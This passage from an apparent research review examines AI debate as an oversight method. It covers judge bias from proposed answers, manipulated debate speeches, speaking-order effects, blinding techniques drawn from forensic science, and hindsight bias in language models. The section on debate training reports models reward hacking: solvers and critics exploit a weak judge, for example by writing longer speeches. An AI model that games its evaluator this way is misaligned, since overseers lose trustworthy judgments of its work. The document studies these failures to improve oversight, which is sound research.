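Measures of over-endorsement also depend on a reliable answer key. In an earlier experiment with other programming tasks, two of the same researchers found that judges accepted 90 per cent of answers marked wrong in debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the answer. They traced the difference to faulty tests. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. A judge who approved the sensible answer was therefore counted as endorsing a wrong one.

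### People who changed their minds

The judges in the experiments above were all AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Of these, 92 read a debate on their own and then answered the question debated, and another 80 took part in a consultancy.

The questions concerned scientific and technical developments that few people know well. Participants chose between two statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for research into such flights and then gave up. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short speeches. After reading it, they chose again. In the consultancy, one copy defended either the true or the false statement, and the participant could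 ask it questions.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), and the small decline with consultancy was not. These two results alone do not show that debate did better than consultancy, because the difference between the two changes may not be significant.

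The changes differ by 18.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 2 to 36, p about 0.03), with a standard error of about 8.8 points based on the numbers of people who switched in each direction. This difference is just significant without correction for multiple tests. The final accuracies, 57.6 and 48.75 per cent, do not differ significantly (p about 0.24).

The groups' different starting points make it hard to choose between these comparisons. The debate group began about 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. If its low start was partly bad luck, some of the rise would have happened anyway as people reconsidered their guesses. The consultancy group also included more people with an accurate view of the general topic (60 per cent, against 51 per cent). The study gives reasonable evidence that debate helped people, but much weaker evidence about how much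 more it helped than consultancy did.

Of the 23 people who changed their answer after a debate, 19 moved to the correct one. More people changed their answer after consultancy, but they moved almost equally toward correct and incorrect answers, as one would expect if people tended to believe whichever case they heard. Consultancy also raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate.

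However, these people overcame their own earlier opinion. Neither statement was presented as a proposed answer, and both had a defender from the start. The gain may come from offsetting, with new information outweighing a mistaken belief. It may also come from cancellation, since two equal advocates give the judge a persuasive explanation for each side, and the judge may overrate both. The experiment could not detect removal because nobody rated individual pieces of evidence. Among people who began with a false view of the general topic, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, so most still chose the false statement after the debate.

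#### AI judges with the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, with mixed results.

| AI judge | Correct before | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
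| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from debate and more opportunities to be misled. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with consultancy, and its accuracy there fell significantly, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent.

The researchers instructed some judge models to hold a false general view, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate made some of these judges more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent correct, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent, even though it had heard a good case for the truth. This is weak evidence about beliefs that a judge forms by reading an answer, because a model told to take a view may be following its instructions when it rejects the evidence.

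Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when judges have to revise a belief. If so, debate is better suited to offsetting a judge's bias than to removing it. The results with people fit this only partly, since those who began with false views appeared to gain the most.

### A debate in which one side had an unfair advantage

Neither study changed how strong the evidence looked while keeping the evidence itself the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) came closer in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI models write debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches using four kinds of manipulation meant to exploit known weaknesses in human judgment, for instance through wording and length.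 None of the four targeted hindsight bias.

Each of 369 people read one debate, either in its original form or with one side rewritten, and named a culprit. They were paid $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct answer. On average, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. This would move a judge from even odds to about 1.4:1. The estimates for the four kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant by itself.

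Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the original argument and never mentioned what was wrong with the new one. The experiment therefore tests whether an opponent can undo the manipulation just by being present and arguing its own case, but not whether it can do so by exposing the manipulation.

The opponent did not remove all of the unfair advantage in these debates. There was little chance for advantages to cancel out, since only one side had one. The opponent could have offset part of the advantage without anyone noticing, because no group read the manipulated speeches without an opponent. If the shift would have been 20 points without an opponent, for example, then the opponent cut it by more than half.

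The 8.6-point figure may also overstate the effect of an ordinary attempt at manipulation. Liu and colleagues first tried each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if it moved at least one of them in the intended direction and none the other way. A model trained to win debates would go through a similar selection, so the figure is still relevant to such a model.

#### People who noticed

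After giving their verdict, participants answered questions about bias in the debate. Only 30 per cent correctly identified which side had used a manipulation, and 11 per cent identified its type. Of the 88 people who identified the side that had used the manipulation, 48 per cent had voted for it, compared with 63 per cent of the others, a significant difference. The 33 who identified the type had also voted for that side less often (46 against 60 per cent), but this difference was not significant.

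People who notice a manipulation may discount the argument, in which case an opponent could help by pointing it out. But the questions came after the verdict, so someone who had already decided against one side might have been readier to call it biased, and would sometimes have been right by chance. A better test would have the opponent name the manipulation before the verdict in half of the debates.

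Among the many participants who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence named the right culprit 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Judges may do better by going back to the facts than by weighing the speeches, but the stories with clearer physical evidence may also have been easier.

### Who speaks first

Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect than the manipulations. Liu and colleagues found that 63 per cent of people named the real culprit when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, compared with 41 per cent when it spoke second. People also voted for the manipulated side 67 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 50 per cent when it spoke second.

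This is what we would expect if people built their picture of the case from the first account and fitted later arguments into it. But each story always had the same speaking order. The side accusing the culprit went first in two stories, and the side accusing the innocent suspect went first in the other two. The first speaker won about 60 per cent of the votes in both pairs, so the advantage did not depend on being right. It could still have arisen because the stronger cases happened to go first, which would not be surprising with only four stories.

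Carro and colleagues showed each debate to their AI judges in both orders. The small models strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B chose the true statement 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for it came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

An earlier study by Carro and colleagues found instead that AI judges favoured the second speaker. Its speakers took turns, so the second could answer what the first had just said. In the newer debates both sides wrote each round at the same time, so neither had that advantage. This may explain why the two sets of AI judges differed, but not the result with people, because the speakers in the detective debates also took turns and the first seemed to benefit. The direction of the effect evidently depends on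 the judge and the format, so researchers cannot correct for it by giving one position a fixed handicap.

If half of the judges see each order, the order effect doesn't favour either side on average, but each judge still reads one side first. The order is harder to vary in proposer-critic debate, because the critic needs an answer to criticise and the judge normally reads that answer first. If judges favour what they read first, the proposer has an advantage in every debate. That advantage would look much like the effect of having an answer in mind, so an experiment would have to vary the order and the presence of the answer separately to tell them apart.

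### When the debaters learn from the judge

The debaters in these three studies did not learn from the verdicts. In training, which is the main intended use of debate, a model changes in whatever way earns it higher rewards, including by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. If a judge consistently overrated certain answers, the model would then give more and more of them.

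Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and stayed fixed during training. In the comparison condition, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether it was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received the remaining share as its reward. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

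Without a critic, the solver's reward went on rising while its solutions got worse, and the judge became steadily less able to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6. Training with the true answers as the reward reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap:

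(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Kenton and colleagues consider the judge's stability more important than the 2 extra points. In real use, nobody would have the true answers, so developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and might train past that point.

The opponent, or critic, also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, the critic began making much longer speeches and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The judge then rejected good solutions along with bad ones, which is the opposite of over-endorsement. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem, but they also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues describe another recent project, by Wells and colleagues, in which training made the solver more accurate but the critic still learned to win with spurious criticisms.

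Rebuttals were more useful here than in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, the solver learned to exploit it sooner, but another round of debate made up for this. A rebuttal may matter little when the critic is trying to be accurate, but much more when the critic has learned to win unfairly, because the solver can then show that an objection is false.

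Of the three effects, this kind of training seems most likely to produce cancellation. The solver and the critic face the same judge and both benefit from its weaknesses, so their unfair advantages may balance as long as neither becomes much better at using them. The need for word limits suggests that this balance is not automatic. But verdicts would also stay steady if the critic had countered the solver's tricks with sound objections, or had led the judge to read the solutions more carefully. To find out, researchers could remove the critic at the end of training and give the judge the same solutions again. If the judge repeated its old mistakes, the critic had been keeping the bias in check without removing it.

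## Keeping the answer from the judge

A judge who is warned or hears an opponent already knows the proposed answer. Blinding withholds the answer until the judge has made a judgment, or at least written down a first version of it. The judge can then report how the evidence looks without the answer instead of having to imagine it, as a warned judge must.

A judge who has to decide whether a particular answer is correct must eventually see it, so blinding can only delay when that happens. Forensic scientists have the same problem, because nobody can compare a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's without looking at both. By contrast, a teacher can mark exam papers without ever learning whose they are, so blinding can be permanent there.

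### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Crime-scene samples often contain very little DNA, or DNA from several people, which makes them hard to interpret. An analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile may take an unclear signal for a match. To prevent this, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed revealing information in stages:

1. The analyst studies the crime-scene sample alone and works out which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed to it, and whether the test may have missed any variants.
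2. The analyst writes down which variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
3. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and updates the list.
4. The analyst calculates how common the remaining possible profiles are in the population.
5. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile.

A case manager, who knows about confessions and other evidence, keeps that information from the analyst throughout.

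Critics replied that the evidence for the problem was thin. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, pointed out that nobody knew how common such bias was in DNA work. Brent Ostrum checked the studies that Krane and colleagues cited in their defence and found that only two had tested qualified fingerprint examiners, five in one study and six in the other.

In a later and larger study, *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave 17 DNA examiners the data from a real rape case without telling them that one attacker had named the suspect in a plea bargain. The original analysts, who knew this, had concluded that they could not exclude the suspect. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four found the data inconclusive. However, knowledge of the case was not randomly assigned, and the 17 also disagreed among themselves, so the original analysts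 might have reached an unusual conclusion without any bias. All 17 also saw the suspect's DNA profile, so the study only concerns hiding the story of the case.

Firearms examiners who review a colleague's work are closer to debate judges, because they too check someone else's conclusion. According to a summary of the field study *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, examiners disagreed on 42.3 per cent of proposed conclusions when the review was blind, but only 12.5 per cent when it was not. More disagreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy, since two careful people can rate the same evidence slightly differently. But a reviewer who rarely disagrees is unlikely to catch many mistakes.

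Writing down a first judgment doesn't stop people from changing it. In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014), 170 examiners marked the details of a crime-scene print before they saw a comparison print. They added or deleted details in 90.3 per cent of the cases where they concluded that both prints came from the same finger. Many of these changes may have been sensible, because a clear print can draw attention to something real that the examiner had missed. But in the study's one false identification, the examiner had added almost all of the matching details after seeing the comparison print.

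The FBI made a similar mistake when it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Its examiners began to see details in the crime-scene print that were only in Mayfield's. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on analysing the crime-scene print first, partly because of this case.

All the examiners in the study by Ulery and colleagues worked in that order, so the study cannot show how many errors the order prevents. It does show why a written record is useful, because without one nobody could have seen how much the false identification depended on late additions. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues, 2015) proposes also restricting the changes. Examiners would record their confidence in each detail before seeing the suspect's sample. If they later wanted to change a confident judgment, another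 examiner who had not seen that sample might have to review it.

### AI models that consult an uninformed copy

People cannot forget an answer on request, but a developer can start a fresh copy of an AI model that never received the answer. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used such copies to test whether models can work out what they would have decided without a certain fact. They tested GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, both now well behind the best models.

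The models answered yes or no to 65 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Each description came in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and in a ninth that mentioned neither gender nor race. The answer to the ninth version shows what a model decides without that information, which nobody can observe directly in a person who already has it.

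Christian and Mazor measured answers in log-odds, or logits, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model says yes. A probability of 50 per cent is 0 logits, and 80 per cent is about 1.4. The table gives the average distance, in either direction, between a model's answer and its uninformed answer.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
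| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Second version of the text without them, and an instruction to use only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave without the information, and telling the models to answer as if they did not know it had the largest effect. If Qwen would have had a 50 per cent chance of saying yes without the information, a gap of 1.34 logits means a 79 per cent chance of saying yes (or no), and a gap of 5.46 logits means a 99.6 per cent chance.

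These gaps can exaggerate the practical effect. A move from 5 to 9 logits only raises the probability of a yes from 99.3 to 99.99 per cent, so we cannot tell from the averages how many decisions changed. The instructions partly worked, since they mostly reduced the models' preference for particular groups, but they also changed the answers in other ways, such as making a yes more likely overall. Some of that may come from the wording of the instruction and not from knowledge of race or gender. To separate these causes, researchers could give the same instruction with a text that had never mentioned race or gender.

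In the last row, even with a clean text, the model did not answer as a fresh copy would. The setup is much like asking people to reread a case file and forget the ending.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for putting questions to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24 per cent of cases and Qwen in 30 per cent. When told to answer as if they did not know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it in 35 per cent and Qwen in 8 per cent. The models did not always hide this information from the copy. GPT-4.1 never stated race or gender outright, but up to a third of its questions still contained "he" or "she".

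When the researchers removed the information themselves and supplied the copy's answer, both models mostly adopted that answer. Their answers were closer to the uninformed ones than when they had no instruction, and neither model detectably favoured any group. The copy's answer is the uninformed answer by definition, so the experiment mainly tested whether a model would accept it.

The models did not always accept a blinded copy's verdict. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 and Qwen read both sides of 60 disputes, for example between roommates, with one side labelled as the user's. Both models tended to side with the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to do so made it side against the user. The researchers then gave each model the verdict of a copy that saw only neutral labels such as "Person D". GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83 per cent of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76 per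 cent when it did not. For Qwen, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent. A developer who wants an uninformed verdict should therefore use the copy's verdict and not let the informed model overrule it.

#### From race and opinions to outcomes

The method is easy to extend to outcomes and proposed answers, since a developer can leave those out of a text too, but the case for preferring the uninformed answer is weaker there. Race should not affect a loan decision, so Christian and Mazor could treat the uninformed decision as the fair one. A proposed answer from a good model is evidence, and a judge who never sees it may be less accurate. The experiments measured how close the models came to their uninformed answers and did not test whether those answers were right.

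The disputes are the better parallel, because the models had to choose between two cases while knowing which one the user preferred. But the models were again supposed to ignore that preference completely, and the disputes had no correct answer.

### When the model already knows what happened

A fresh copy of the model lacks only what was in the conversation, so it still has everything the model learned in training, which may include the outcome. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested this by giving 15 models from seven companies economic data from particular months and asking them to suggest how markets would move. Jia then compared their answers for months of crisis, such as September 2008, with their answers for calm years.

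One version included the date, and in another Jia removed the date and anything else that identified it. Suppose that with the date, a model makes gloomy predictions 70 per cent of the time for crisis months and 40 per cent for calm ones, a gap of 30 points. Without the date, the figures are 50 and 40 per cent, a gap of 10. The date has then widened the gap by 20 points, although the economic data are the same.

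All six models from 2026 showed a significant effect of this kind, as did four of the five from 2025. The effect was not significant in any of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. Jia also gave the data false dates, shifted by 66 months, and the pessimism tended to follow the false date. This suggests that the date prompted the models to draw on what they had learned about the period, but it does not show that they recalled how markets had moved.

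Instructions are a weak remedy here too. Jia cites work by Li and colleagues in which models were told to reason as if they knew nothing about events after a certain date, and a 52 per cent performance gap remained between pretended and real ignorance.

An AI debate judge that learned the correct answer in training still knows it when the proposed answer is hidden. This was probably true of many of the judges in the study by Carro and colleagues. Researchers can avoid the problem by using questions that nobody had answered when the judge was trained.

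#### Newer models and a direct test of hindsight

One recent result is more favourable to instructions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) is mainly about whether models judge better when they give five weighted estimates instead of one, but one of its experiments tested hindsight bias directly. Models read about 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and estimated how likely each outcome was. They did this either without knowing what had happened or after being told and asked to set it aside.

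Fischhoff's students had rated a known ending 9.2 points too high under a similar request. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash instead all gave the known outcome a slightly lower probability on average than they did without knowing it. When Jhang left out the request, estimates rose by 3.9 points for Sonnet and by 0.9 for Gemini at its higher setting, the two cases in which the study confirmed an effect. Asking for five estimates did not generally help, and with Gemini at the higher setting it raised the estimates of known outcomes by about 4 points.

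These models may have overcorrected, but Jhang does not claim to know the cause. The situations came from a public collection that may have been in the models' training data, and the uninformed estimates were noisy.

The contrast with Christian and Mazor is also smaller than it looks. Jhang averaged shifts in both directions, so a model that went 10 points too high on one question and 10 too low on another would show no bias. Christian and Mazor ignored direction, so they would have given the same model an average error of 10 points. An instruction can therefore remove a consistent lean towards the outcome and still leave individual judgments far from those made without knowing it.

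### What a debate can hide

The most thorough option is to hide the proposed answer while the judge studies the problem. The judge sees it only after writing down the conditions a correct answer must satisfy and how strongly each piece of evidence favours each possibility. This works even when the judge's task is to check that answer. Before reading a program, for example, a judge could choose some test inputs and work out the correct outputs, much as a DNA analyst lists the variants that would exclude a person.

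The extra step takes time, and it helps least where debate is most needed, because a judge who cannot make sense of a problem alone will not write good tests for it. A judge may also cling to a mistaken first opinion after seeing a better answer. The protection ends when the answer appears, so it does not cover evidence that first comes up in the debate.

A second possibility is to show the judge both answers but hide which one the model favours. Recchia and colleagues describe this as the ideal position for a debate judge, though they doubt that real judges will always be in it. Fingerprint examiners face a similar problem with computer searches, which rank possible matches by score. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes plans to remove the score and shuffle the list, but adds that the idea needs more research.

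Hiding the model's preference from the judge discards useful information if the model is usually right, but someone else can add it back afterwards. In the earlier example, the evidence was worth 2:1 and the proposal 3:1. A judge who does not know which answer the model prefers can report 2:1, and a second person or a simple program can multiply that by 3:1 to get 6:1. Krane and colleagues divide the work between analyst and case manager in the same way. The earlier caution about counting the same evidence twice still applies.

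The approach also needs two believable answers. A long proof or program may have only one candidate, and then the judge knows what the model proposed. Even with two, the model may argue more fluently for the answer it would have chosen, which could reveal its preference.

Researchers can't hide the order of the arguments from a judge, but they can give two judges the arguments in opposite orders and average the verdicts. This takes twice as many judgments, but it also reveals cases where the two judges disagree, which may need a closer look. With AI judges, researchers can use two fresh copies of the same model.

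Researchers could also have the critic solve the problem before reading the proposed answer. Critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues often adopted the proposer's framing, and solving the problem first might reduce this, though it would require a second solution every time.

### An experiment to measure the effect

An experiment could test blinding, warnings and opponents together. Each judge would receive a question with two possible answers and a passage of evidence, and an AI system would propose one of the answers. Half of the proposals would be wrong, and the judges would know this. The researchers would then make three random choices for each judge:

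- whether the judge sees the proposed answer before rating the evidence or only afterwards
- whether the judge first reads a warning about the influence of proposed answers or a neutral text of the same length
- whether the judge later reads an opponent's argument or a second statement from the proposer

This gives eight groups. Judges would rate how many times more likely the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. Everyone would then see the proposed answer, read the arguments, rate the same evidence again and give a verdict.

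The first ratings show whether seeing the answer makes the evidence look stronger, and whether a warning prevents this. The second ratings show whether the opponent has removed the bias or only offset it. If the bias has been removed, the informed judges' ratings will have returned to the level of the blinded judges' first ratings.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that blinding raises the accuracy of verdicts from 50 to 58 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

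n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judges, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2436 + 0.25) / 0.08² ≈ 605

or about 1,200 judges in total.

Finding out whether an opponent makes blinding unnecessary takes more judges. Suppose blinding adds 8 points without an opponent and nothing with one. The difference between those two effects, called an interaction, is also 8 points, but estimating it requires four groups instead of two, and each group adds random error. Each group therefore needs about 1,200 judges, for a total of about 4,800, four times as many as before. The eight-group design can use the same 4,800, with 600 in each group, because warned and unwarned judges can be combined for this comparison. Testing whether a warning changes the interaction by 8 points would take about 19,000 judges.

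Existing experiments with people are far smaller. The first study by Recchia and colleagues and the experiment by Liu and colleagues each had fewer than 400 participants.

The study needs fewer judges if each one decides several cases. If each decides ten, and one judge's verdicts are only weakly correlated (0.1), about 115 judges per group can replace 605. The evidence ratings also need fewer judges than the verdicts. If seeing the proposed answer shifts the ratings by 0.39 standard deviations, the average for hindsight bias, about 100 judges per group are enough to detect the shift.

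AI judges make the experiment even cheaper, since fresh copies of a model can judge every case under all eight conditions and the researchers can compare the results case by case. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes on the same question, so running more of them adds little information. The researchers would need many different questions and several different models.
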